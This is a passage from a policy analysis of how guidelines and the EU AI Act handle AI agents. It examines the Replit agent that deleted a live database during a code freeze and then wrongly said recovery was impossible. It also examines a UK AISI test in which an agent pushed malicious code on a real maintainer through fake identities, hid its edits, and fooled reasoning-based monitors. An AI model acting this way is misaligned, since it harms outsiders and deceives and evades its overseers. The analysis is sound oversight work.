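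Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This may be the most useful promise, because directors who were warned in writing about an unsafe agent cannot later claim that nobody told them. But none of the four points, as Mascellino describes them, commits the company to publishing the reports, so a customer may never learn what an auditor found.

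### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump argued that the companies have a lot to lose if something goes wrong and will be "policing each other". Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they cannot see one another's internal logs, and their shared interest in avoiding strict laws gives them a reason to stay quiet.

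The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that lawmakers may eventually turn the accord's steps into law. For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It may not change much at the companies, since they were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump said he would name a person and a committee of about ten to oversee the agreement. Within a week he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Its members can put political pressure on the companies, but they would need legal power beyond the accord to force a company to submit to an audit.

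A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised audits it never commissioned would risk FTC action. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. This is weak evidence that the FTC will ignore the pledge, because Trump was talking mostly about criminals and other bad actors. Private lawsuits may matter more. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, and the plaintiffs argue that the autonomy of its models does not free the company from liability.

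Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, thinks the commitment balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Critics mostly object to the lack of enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns more generally against treating voluntary rules as permanent. Canada's code illustrates this danger, since its drafters expected a law to follow but the bill failed. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the White House accord as a start, which is fair if laws or published audits follow.

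### Agents built by customers and agents inside the company

Suppose the wholesaler's agent runs on a signatory's newest model, which it reaches over the internet. The signatory owns and has deployed the model, so on a plain reading the promise about hacking applies no matter who built the software around it. In practice, the signatory can inspect the text the model reads and writes, and can block a request that looks like an attack, but it usually cannot see the permissions the wholesaler intended to grant. If the agent opens the payroll files with an ordinary employee's account, the signatory sees only that the agent read some files.

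The promise does not cover ordinary mistakes either. An agent that orders 10,000 boxes of paper, or splits a $9,000 purchase in two, is using a system it has permission to use. The wider duty to monitor alignment might cover the split purchase, because the agent has worked around a rule, but the model's developer would first have to know the rule existed.

Signatories have even less control over models that customers can download. Google, Meta and Nvidia have released such models. A firm can run one on its own computers without sending any data back to the developer, so the developer can test the model before release but cannot monitor what it does afterwards. The firm may also retrain the model, which can weaken the safeguards the developer tested.

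How far the commitment covers agents that a signatory uses inside its own business depends largely on the meaning of "deployment". In ordinary usage, a company deploys an agent when it puts the agent to work, even if only to write the company's own code. California's act uses "deploy" more narrowly, to mean making a model available to others, and therefore deals with internal use in a separate provision. If the commitment uses the word in the Californian sense, a company would not have to monitor a finished model that only its own engineers use. The promise about hacking would still apply, because its wording does not limit it to a particular stage.

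Tests raise a similar problem. Anthropic's four cases happened during evaluation, which is neither training nor deployment in the narrow sense. Sometimes an outside body runs the test, as in the UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026. The broader reading of "deployment" is probably better, because it would be odd for the commitment to exclude the kind of event that seems to have prompted it. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must address risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases, and the broader reading fits that argument. Agents strengthen the argument, because an agent inside an AI company may have access to the source code and to the computers that train the next model, and few customers would give an agent comparable access.

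### A strong model without tools and a weaker one with write access

The G7 code, the Seoul commitments and the Joint Commitment all apply to the most advanced models, so Osmond and Jego's objection to the G7 principles applies to all three. They object that the principles cover a strong model without tools but may miss a weaker one with database access. For example, the wholesaler might be considering the strongest model on the market, which a manager consults through a chat window, and a much weaker model that can write to the database of orders and suppliers' bank details.

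If the strong model recommends a dishonest supplier, nothing happens until the manager acts on the advice, but if the weaker model confuses two suppliers, the firm may pay the wrong one before anyone checks. If the weaker model updates 200 records a day and makes a damaging mistake once in every 1,000 updates, the wholesaler would have a damaged record every five days on average.

| | No tools | Write access to the database |
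|---|---|---|
| Strong model | Persuasive bad advice, or help with an attack that a person carries out | Few slips, but an ability to complete long plans and perhaps get around limits |
| Weaker model | Bad advice that a manager is more likely to notice | More frequent slips that take effect at once |

The objection is right about accidents of this kind, but these codes largely address a different danger. A strong model's instructions for making a chemical weapon can be dangerous even if the model has no tools. For that risk, it makes sense to select systems by model capability.

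Capability also matters for agents, because stronger models can carry out longer and riskier plans. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes 500 correct steps in a row. Under the assumptions in Liu's calculation of how small errors compound, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 0.7% chance of finishing, while one that gets 99.9% right has about a 61% chance. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the agent more than 90 times as likely to complete the attack. A threshold on the model therefore still has some use, because it identifies the agents that could complete such a plan.

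The calculation makes weak models look safer than they are, because an agent can try again. With 100 attempts, the 99% agent would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once if nobody noticed the failures and stopped it. Monitoring and permissions therefore matter even for a model that is very unlikely to succeed on a single attempt.

Capability and permissions also affect each other. Anthropic's models could reach other organisations from their test environments, but a model with little hacking skill would probably have done much less with the same connection. A strong model may also find a weakness in its permissions that a weaker one would miss. But a better model makes fewer mistakes, so replacing the weak model in the wholesaler's database could reduce accidents while increasing the harm an attacker could do by taking control of the agent.

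There is also a practical reason to place duties on the model's developer. The developer can test a model once, before thousands of firms build agents on it, and any training that helps the model resist prompt injection benefits all those firms. Neither the wholesaler nor most other deployers could do this work.

Another problem is that "most advanced" is a relative term, so a model can drop out of scope when competitors release better ones. An agent built in 2024 on one of the best models of the time might now fall outside the G7 code, although its model, tools and database access have not changed. A fixed threshold would avoid this, but it would cover more and more ordinary models as the technology improved. Neither threshold would settle whether the wholesaler's agent should be able to change a supplier's bank details. That requires a rule about permissions that the deployer would have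 to follow whichever model it had chosen.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Outsiders can check what developers publish about their agents, but seldom whether developers keep their promises when building them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues (2026) examined 30 highly agentic and widely used agents. They studied a small number of prominent products in depth because they reasoned that the most widely deployed agents probably have the largest effects. For each agent, they recorded information in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider ecosystem, evaluation, and safety.

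The developers disclosed much more about what their agents could do than about how safe they were. Only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 of all 30 agents, developers published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 they gave no information about testing by outsiders.

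All three developers had accepted the Seoul commitments and later signed the Joint Commitment. The pledges may have encouraged them to publish, but these developers are also among the richest and most scrutinized AI companies, so they might have published the same evaluations anyway. A company that publishes no results may still have done testing. For example, a firm that sells agents to banks may show them its results under a confidentiality agreement, but a small wholesaler is less likely to receive such information.

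Most of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT models, Claude or Gemini. Their builders may therefore rely on the model developer's safety tests, which could not have covered the tools and permissions the builders added later. A customer may see a long safety report for the model and assume that it also covers the agent, when quite possibly nobody has tested the model with those tools and permissions.

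The previous edition of the index covered 67 systems, fewer than 10% of which had a reported safety evaluation by outsiders. In the 2025 edition, seven of the 30 agents (23%) had at least some information about outside testing. Disclosure may have improved, but Staufer and colleagues also revised their selection criteria and concentrated on prominent products, whose developers can more easily afford outside testers. It is therefore unclear from the two editions how much of the increase is due to better disclosure.

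In 2026 the largest developers disclosed more about failures. The reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta describe what models did to real systems, which a laboratory score cannot show. However, a company can report only the failures it has noticed, and the reports give a buyer little idea of how often such failures occur. These developers also have staff who look for incidents, and smaller companies that build agents on the same models may have had similar incidents and missed them.

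When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it also warned investors in its prospectus that autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm", because errors, misalignment or security exploits may have real-world consequences, as Duball reports. A company can face penalties under US law for misleading investors, so Anthropic has a stronger legal reason to be accurate in a prospectus than in a voluntary pledge. However, the warning is too general to help the wholesaler decide which of two agents it could more safely connect to its database.

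## Two incidents checked against the general guidelines

Two well-documented failures test the guidelines more directly than the results developers choose to publish. In July 2025, a coding agent sold by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. A year later, an agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Definitions as broad as the OECD's cover both agents, so the question is whether the guidelines' advice would have helped.

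### The deletion of SaaStr's database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for the business software industry. He was "vibe coding" an app with Replit's agent, describing what he wanted in ordinary language. By the ninth day he had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. He warned it eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr. The agent queried the database, got empty results and then ran commands that deleted the database, along with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

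When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" (Fortune, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware, it also gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. These replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's documentation already described a rollback function that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out, and Lemkin recovered the records himself.

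SaaStr and Fortune both report that the data was recovered, so the harm was smaller than some accounts suggest. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss, but its text is partly AI-generated. SaaStr lost time and much of its trust in the product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

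Replit developed the agent and SaaStr deployed it, but SaaStr had not really chosen the agent's permissions. Replit's product used the same database for development and live customers, so an agent that could edit test data could also delete live data. SaaStr concedes that it never imagined the two shared a database. The executives and companies in the records had no say in these arrangements.

### An instruction not to act and a permission that prevents it

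The code freeze was an instruction that nothing in the system enforced. When the model proposed a deletion, the surrounding software passed the command to the database, which ran it because the agent's account had permission to delete data. If the account had only been able to read live data, the database would have returned an error, regardless of how the model interpreted the freeze.

Repeating the warning eleven times may have made a deletion less likely, but it could not block one if the model proposed it. SaaStr states that enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible" within Replit's architecture, so Lemkin was using the only control he had. A more cautious deployer could still have limited the damage by building the app with invented records and testing the rollback function before relying on it.

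The wholesaler could make the same mistake during a stocktake. A manager might tell the purchasing agent not to place orders until Monday and assume it will comply. To guarantee that no orders go through, the manager has to make the ordering system reject the agent's orders until then.

Permissions have drawbacks too. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion, but a person would then have had to make any useful repair to the live data. Someone must also foresee the harmful action, since a rule against deleting records doesn't help much if the agent can overwrite each one with a blank. Instructions are still necessary for everything that software cannot easily check, such as whether an email to a supplier is polite, but they are a weak way to protect the only copy of a database.

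### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". He announced several changes within 72 hours, according to SaaStr. Some would have helped more than others.

| Change | Likely effect on a repeat of the incident |
|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use | Prevents the agent from deleting live data while it builds the app |
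| Improved rollback | Makes recovery quicker, but does not prevent the deletion |
| Agent can consult Replit's documentation | Makes a false answer about recovery less likely |
| Mode for planning and discussion only | Lets the user ask questions without risking changes; SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze |

Only the separation of the databases limits the agent's permissions in a way that would have stopped the deletion. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that Replit first released this separation as a trial version. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data through a read-only copy.

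The protection has limits. When a user publishes a new version of an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one, and some of these can remove data. Replit's software flags such changes and waits for approval, so the protection here depends on the user, who may approve them without reading. The restriction applies to the database that Replit manages. If an app stores its data with another company, the agent's access presumably depends on the credentials the user has supplied.

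Replit also took a long time to replace the old design. Some apps that users had copied from one another, including their published versions, continued to share a database until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore a live database only to a point within the last seven days, so a deletion that goes unnoticed for two weeks could still be permanent.

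### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI tests new models to find out what they could do if misused. In July 2026 it challenged agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and ran this cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

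In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other real people, and left notes that agents in later runs found and used. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within about an hour.

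AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged its model's behaviour severe.

Anthropic was the model's developer and AISI was its deployer, though AISI's aim was to test the agent rather than profit from it. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the model's full capability. The agent therefore did not escape from anything. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, argues that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure such human decisions.

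AISI correctly stresses that these conditions do not reflect how companies offer frontier models to the public. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety filters of its public counterpart, Fable 5. The test was therefore closer to some real uses than it might seem.

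### Whether a clearer instruction would have been enough

AISI had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people or to keep its activity within the simulated network. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. Better instructions might not have solved the problem, though, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

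In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of clearer information by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. A long-running agent's software periodically condenses the record of its work into a summary, and the researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials, yet when asked directly, it mostly answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some of them it depended on how the researchers worded the question.

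The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly ordered the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials. The order worked much better than the facts alone, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an action that could harm strangers. With so few trials, the true rate in this setting could be from about 3% to 31%. It might be lower if the order came in the operator's prompt, where such limits usually go.

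A deployer also cannot count on a newer model to solve the problem. Anthropic's later models attacked less often in AISI's simulations, and one did not attack at all, but they were more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats improving model behaviour as an addition to technical limits. It argues that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has a permitted solution.

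Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning may accept this claim. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a separate Mythos 5 incident for this reason. A firm that monitors an agent should therefore check the agent's actions against the facts as well as read its explanations.

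Both October investigations are limited because AISI was examining its own test and Anthropic was examining its own model. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### The maintainer's position

Guidelines mostly divide duties among those who build, supply, deploy and use AI. The maintainer did none of these things. They had no contract with AISI or Anthropic, could not set the agent's permissions and did not know about the test.

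Some general provisions do protect outsiders. The agent's fake identities went against the OECD's transparency principle, since the maintainer could reject the code but couldn't find out who was responsible for the accounts behind it. AISI later informed the people affected, as NIST's framework advises, working with GitHub, which hosted the project. These provisions help once somebody has noticed the problem, but they include no guidance for testers on keeping their agents away from strangers.

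The human checkpoint that stopped the malicious code belonged to the maintainer's project. AISI had none of its own, so in practice it relied on an outsider who had never agreed to supervise its test. A small supplier that receives a mistaken order from the wholesaler's agent is in a better position, because it chose to trade with the wholesaler and can ask for terms that cover such mistakes.

The maintainer may also have a weak negligence claim, because such claims usually require a loss and refusing the code prevented most of it. A less careful maintainer whose users had been harmed would probably have had a stronger case. The Record reports that such incidents have raised questions among policymakers about liability and disclosure standards. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that clearer civil liability might address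 some failures in testing, and that people must take responsibility for the agents they create and deploy.

### Sorting the failures

The failures fall into three groups, though some of the placements are debatable.

| Failure | Closest advice at the time | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent could delete live data while building an app | ISO/IEC 27001, a general security standard, on separating development from live systems | Advice existed and Replit did not follow it |
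| Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim about recovery | General advice to check AI output before relying on it | Advice existed and Lemkin did not follow it |
| AISI kept internet access open as models became more capable | NIST's advice to keep reassessing risks; AISI's own guidelines on test environments | Advice existed and AISI did not follow it in time |
| The code freeze was only an instruction | OECD and NIST provisions on overriding or disengaging a system | Too general |
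| Nobody watched the AISI agents' actions as they happened | General advice to monitor systems | Too general |
| Agents in separate runs used one another's notes and accounts | None | No advice applied |
| An agent under test chose a stranger as its target | None on preventing it | No advice applied |

The most useful advice for Replit came from ordinary software security. Separating the two databases would almost certainly have prevented the loss of live data, and engineers had recommended this long before anyone sold coding agents. The general AI guidelines include this advice only indirectly, through NIST's reference to its Cybersecurity Framework. The guidelines apply much better to the false claim about recovery, because that was text for a person to read and check, like a chatbot's output. In its account, SaaStr calls for shared security standards for the industry but does not mention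 the NIST framework or any other AI guideline. This suggests but does not prove that the existing guidelines had not reached this deployer.

A provision on overriding a system could easily have given Replit false confidence. Lemkin could tell the agent to stop, and a company could record that as a means of override. Only a reader who already knew the difference between an instruction and a permission would see that this was not enough. Singapore's framework for agents addresses this problem directly by favoring limits that software enforces, but it came out six months after the deletion.

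AISI's network access is a clearer case of an organisation not applying advice it had. AISI used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and it admits it did not revisit the risk quickly enough. But NIST's general advice also recommends testing under conditions similar to actual use. Since real attackers have the internet, a conscientious tester could read this as a reason to leave the connection open.

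Martin would probably classify the monitoring failure more harshly. He told Scientific American that "You just don't test without monitoring". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that monitoring designed for the test should have been running from the start. But AISI did have general security monitoring, which caught the agent. Advice to monitor a system does not specify whether general security monitoring is enough or whether someone must follow each action, so "too general" seems the fairer assessment.

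The two failures with no applicable advice are less worrying than they seem, because denying agents permission to post on public websites would have prevented both. An agent could still download its tools, but it could not use those sites to press a maintainer to accept its code or leave notes for other agents. NIST and its partner agencies recommended limiting agents to approved network destinations in October 2026, three months too late to help AISI. If the approved destinations include a site where people both download tools and talk to one another, the limit also has to distinguish reading from posting.

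### Whether two prominent incidents can show how common such failures are

Both incidents are famous because they were dramatic, so they cannot show how often agents fail. Lemkin described his experience in public posts, but a firm whose agent quietly damages its records has little reason to tell anyone. News coverage also leaves out the many agents that obey a freeze. Prominent stories also lose detail as they spread. A year after the deletion, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quoted Fortune's account of it as an example of the risks of agents, but did not mention that the data was recovered.

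The objection is correct, and the available figures do not resolve it. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million. The first rate is about ten million times the second, and neither applies to an agent that buys paper. AISI's agents had a hacking task and an open internet connection, whereas Anthropic deliberately searched a wide range of material, and its first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million transcripts.

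Järviniemi and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that the behaviour is not limited to one model. In the 100 simulated scenarios they built, six of the eight models they tested sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. But the scenarios were also all cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers do not claim that the results extend to other work.

The Replit deletion alone shows that a clear and repeated instruction does not reliably protect data that an agent has permission to delete. But the wholesaler can't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing deletions compared with, say, duplicate orders, which are less dramatic but may well cost more over a year. To decide that, the firm would also need to know how many agents with similar permissions run for a year without an accident, and a database of reported incidents does not count them.

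## The EU and China: regulating agents without and with a definition

Most of the guidelines described so far are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It also applies to foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the output. The Act does not define agents. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies published a policy document that does define them, but the document does not itself impose duties on companies.

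### How the AI Act reaches the purchasing agent

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD, so it covers the purchasing agent for the same reasons. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents satisfy every element of the definition. They think legislators deliberately left out a separate definition of agents because they did not want to update the text for each new architecture.

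Meeting the definition alone brings few duties, because most requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its developer (the "provider") intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, which include education, recruitment and the courts. Buying office supplies is not a listed use. Similarly, Nannini and colleagues find that an agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. Otherwise, the main law they list for it is the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

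Some of the Act's rules apply whatever the level of risk. It prohibits harmful manipulation, so an agent that deceived a sole trader into a ruinous deal could conceivably break this ban. Developers must also design agents that deal directly with people to be recognisable as AI, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this duty. They contain wording specifically about agents, according to *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The purchasing agent's email to a salesperson should therefore disclose that it comes from AI. The duty probably does not apply if only the supplier's own agent reads the email, because no person is involved.

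The Act also regulates the model inside the agent. Developers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, must document them for the companies that build on them. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The main threshold is the amount of computation used to train the model. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the European Commission's advice service, says that a model's autonomy or tool use can also be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. This partly answers the objection that such rules consider only how advanced a model is. But the Commission still judges the model in general, and will not know that a wholesaler has connected it to suppliers' bank details.

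Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so it is another voluntary guideline that has gained legal weight. It deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that developers who follow the code must test a model with tools and surrounding software as well as with single requests. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These do not include purchasing mistakes, such as an agent ordering 10,000 unwanted boxes of paper.

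In an early test of its rules on models, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One issue is whether the Act covers a model that gets out of a test environment. The Act excludes testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A simulated exercise in which the agent reaches real organisations does not clearly fit either description.

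### The timetable after the July 2026 amendment

EU governments gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect in July and postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products.

| Date | Rules that start to apply | Example |
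|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | The model behind the purchasing agent |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement begins | An agent that emails salespeople |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August | An older agent that writes marketing text |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses | An agent that ranks job applicants |
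| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products | An agent that controls a safety function in a lift |

In early December 2026, a company can therefore still sell an agent that ranks job applicants without meeting the high-risk requirements, and it will be able to for about another year. Data protection and employment law already apply to such an agent.

### Agents that can do many tasks

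Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its developer describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for software that does one job, but a company might sell the wholesaler's agent as an assistant for any back-office task. The wholesaler could use it to buy paper and later have it rank 60 applicants for a warehouse job. Recruitment is a high-risk use, even though the agent's software, model and permissions haven't changed.

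Legal scholars had disagreed over whether a developer could avoid the high-risk rules simply by stating a harmless purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a system counts as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

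The draft also closes two ways around the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, having a manager approve the ranking would not change the classification. Enzai explains that the draft treats agents that work together towards a high-risk decision as one system, so dividing the work between one agent that reads CVs and another that scores them would not change it either.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They may also be less useful than the Commission hopes, because the easiest response for a developer is to repeat the same exclusion in every contract, manual and advertisement. The agent could still rank applicants if somebody asked, just as an agent can exceed a spending limit that exists only in its prompt. Blocking its access to recruitment software would be more effective, but the passage on intended purpose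 calls only for clear and consistent descriptions.

Osmond and Jego see the Act's reliance on a static intended purpose as its foundational flaw, because an agent finds its own path to a goal. This argument partly confuses an agent's steps with its purpose. The purchasing agent may find a supplier nobody mentioned, but it is still buying paper. The objection is much stronger for an agent with a vague goal, such as cutting the warehouse's costs. That agent might begin by comparing paper prices and end by assessing which employees pack too slowly. Evaluating workers' performance is a high-risk use, yet neither the developer nor the wholesaler would have chosen it.

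### Adding tools to somebody else's model

Osmond and Jego also criticise the Act for assigning liability to two rigid roles, the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it, but the roles are more flexible than that. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent runs on another company's model, the model and the system are both regulated, and each has its own provider. One firm can also be both provider and deployer. If the wholesaler's own staff connect a model to the inventory and ordering systems, the wholesaler probably becomes the provider of the resulting agent.

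According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a firm that buys a finished agent and then changes it may take on a provider's duties in three cases: it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the wholesaler gives its purchasing agent a new tool that pays invoices from the firm's bank account. This fits none of the three cases, so the wholesaler remains a deployer with few duties, even though the tool could greatly increase its losses from a single mistake.

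By contrast, if the agent's developer had properly excluded recruitment, using the agent to rank the warehouse applicants changes its purpose, and the wholesaler may become the provider of a high-risk system. Once the rules apply, the wholesaler would need to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation and have the system assessed, which is a heavy burden for a firm that wanted help with 60 CVs.

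The July amendment gives such firms some help by requiring the original developer to supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that these duties do not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one. A careful developer will specify this anyway, to keep its own product out of the high-risk category. The wholesaler would then have the provider's duties but no right under this provision to the developer's help.

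That may be fair to the developer, who warned against the use and did not profit from it. But it does little to protect the applicants, because the firm now responsible for assessing the agent knows the least about it. The model's developer has more expertise, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it cannot foresee risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular setting. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how to divide these responsibilities.

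### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

A high-risk system must pass an assessment before it goes on the market, and needs a new one after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system complies. Replacing the model inside a recruitment agent might well qualify. It is less clear whether a change that comes from using the agent would. For example, the agent might record in its memory that two recent hires from one employment agency left within a month, and afterwards rank that agency's candidates lower. Nobody would have altered the software, but the agent would no longer treat applicants as it did in the assessment.

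The Act allows for some of this, because expected changes that a developer describes in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. For the recruitment agent, the developer would have to specify what the memory may contain and how much it may affect a ranking. The developer could also run the same 100 invented applications through the agent every month, compare the rankings and trace any difference to a particular note.

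Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent with monthly tests and a readable memory could still comply, but quite a few designs would not, including agents whose developers cannot explain why a ranking changed.

The assessment may also fit agents poorly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer, which exists for recognising images but not for a task such as allocating scarce housing assistance. They find the robustness requirement more promising. In a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) add that the attacks the Act lists do not include prompt injection. This gap seems smaller than they suggest, because the list does include inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably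 covers a fraudulent instruction in an email.

Technical standards should settle some of these points. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish them in the last quarter of 2026, and Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts that could still change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a June report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the Commission's AI Office is also preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

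### Oversight duties for high-risk systems only

Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand and override the output and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The people in charge should also be able to keep automation bias in mind. These duties will apply to the recruitment agent from December 2027, but they do not apply to the purchasing agent, which can spend $200,000 a day.

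Gardhouse and colleagues begin their paper with a real experiment that resembles the purchasing agent. Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, where it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The Act does not treat running a shop as a high-risk use, so its oversight duties would not have applied to either version.

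The limit makes sense because the Act is mainly about health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that lets an agent waste its money has mostly harmed itself, while a rejected job applicant never agreed to deal with the agent and may not know why the application failed. Requiring human checkpoints for every agent would also be expensive, and people often approve requests without reading them.

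The limit is harder to defend when an agent harms outsiders in other ways. Neither writing code nor testing computer security is a listed high-risk use. The EU's oversight duties would therefore probably not have covered an agent like Replit's, which deleted a customer's live data, or one that pressured a stranger to accept malicious code. Nannini and colleagues identify eight other sets of EU legislation that may affect an agent, including rules on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. These can require secure design or compensation for damage, but none imposes a general duty to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval.

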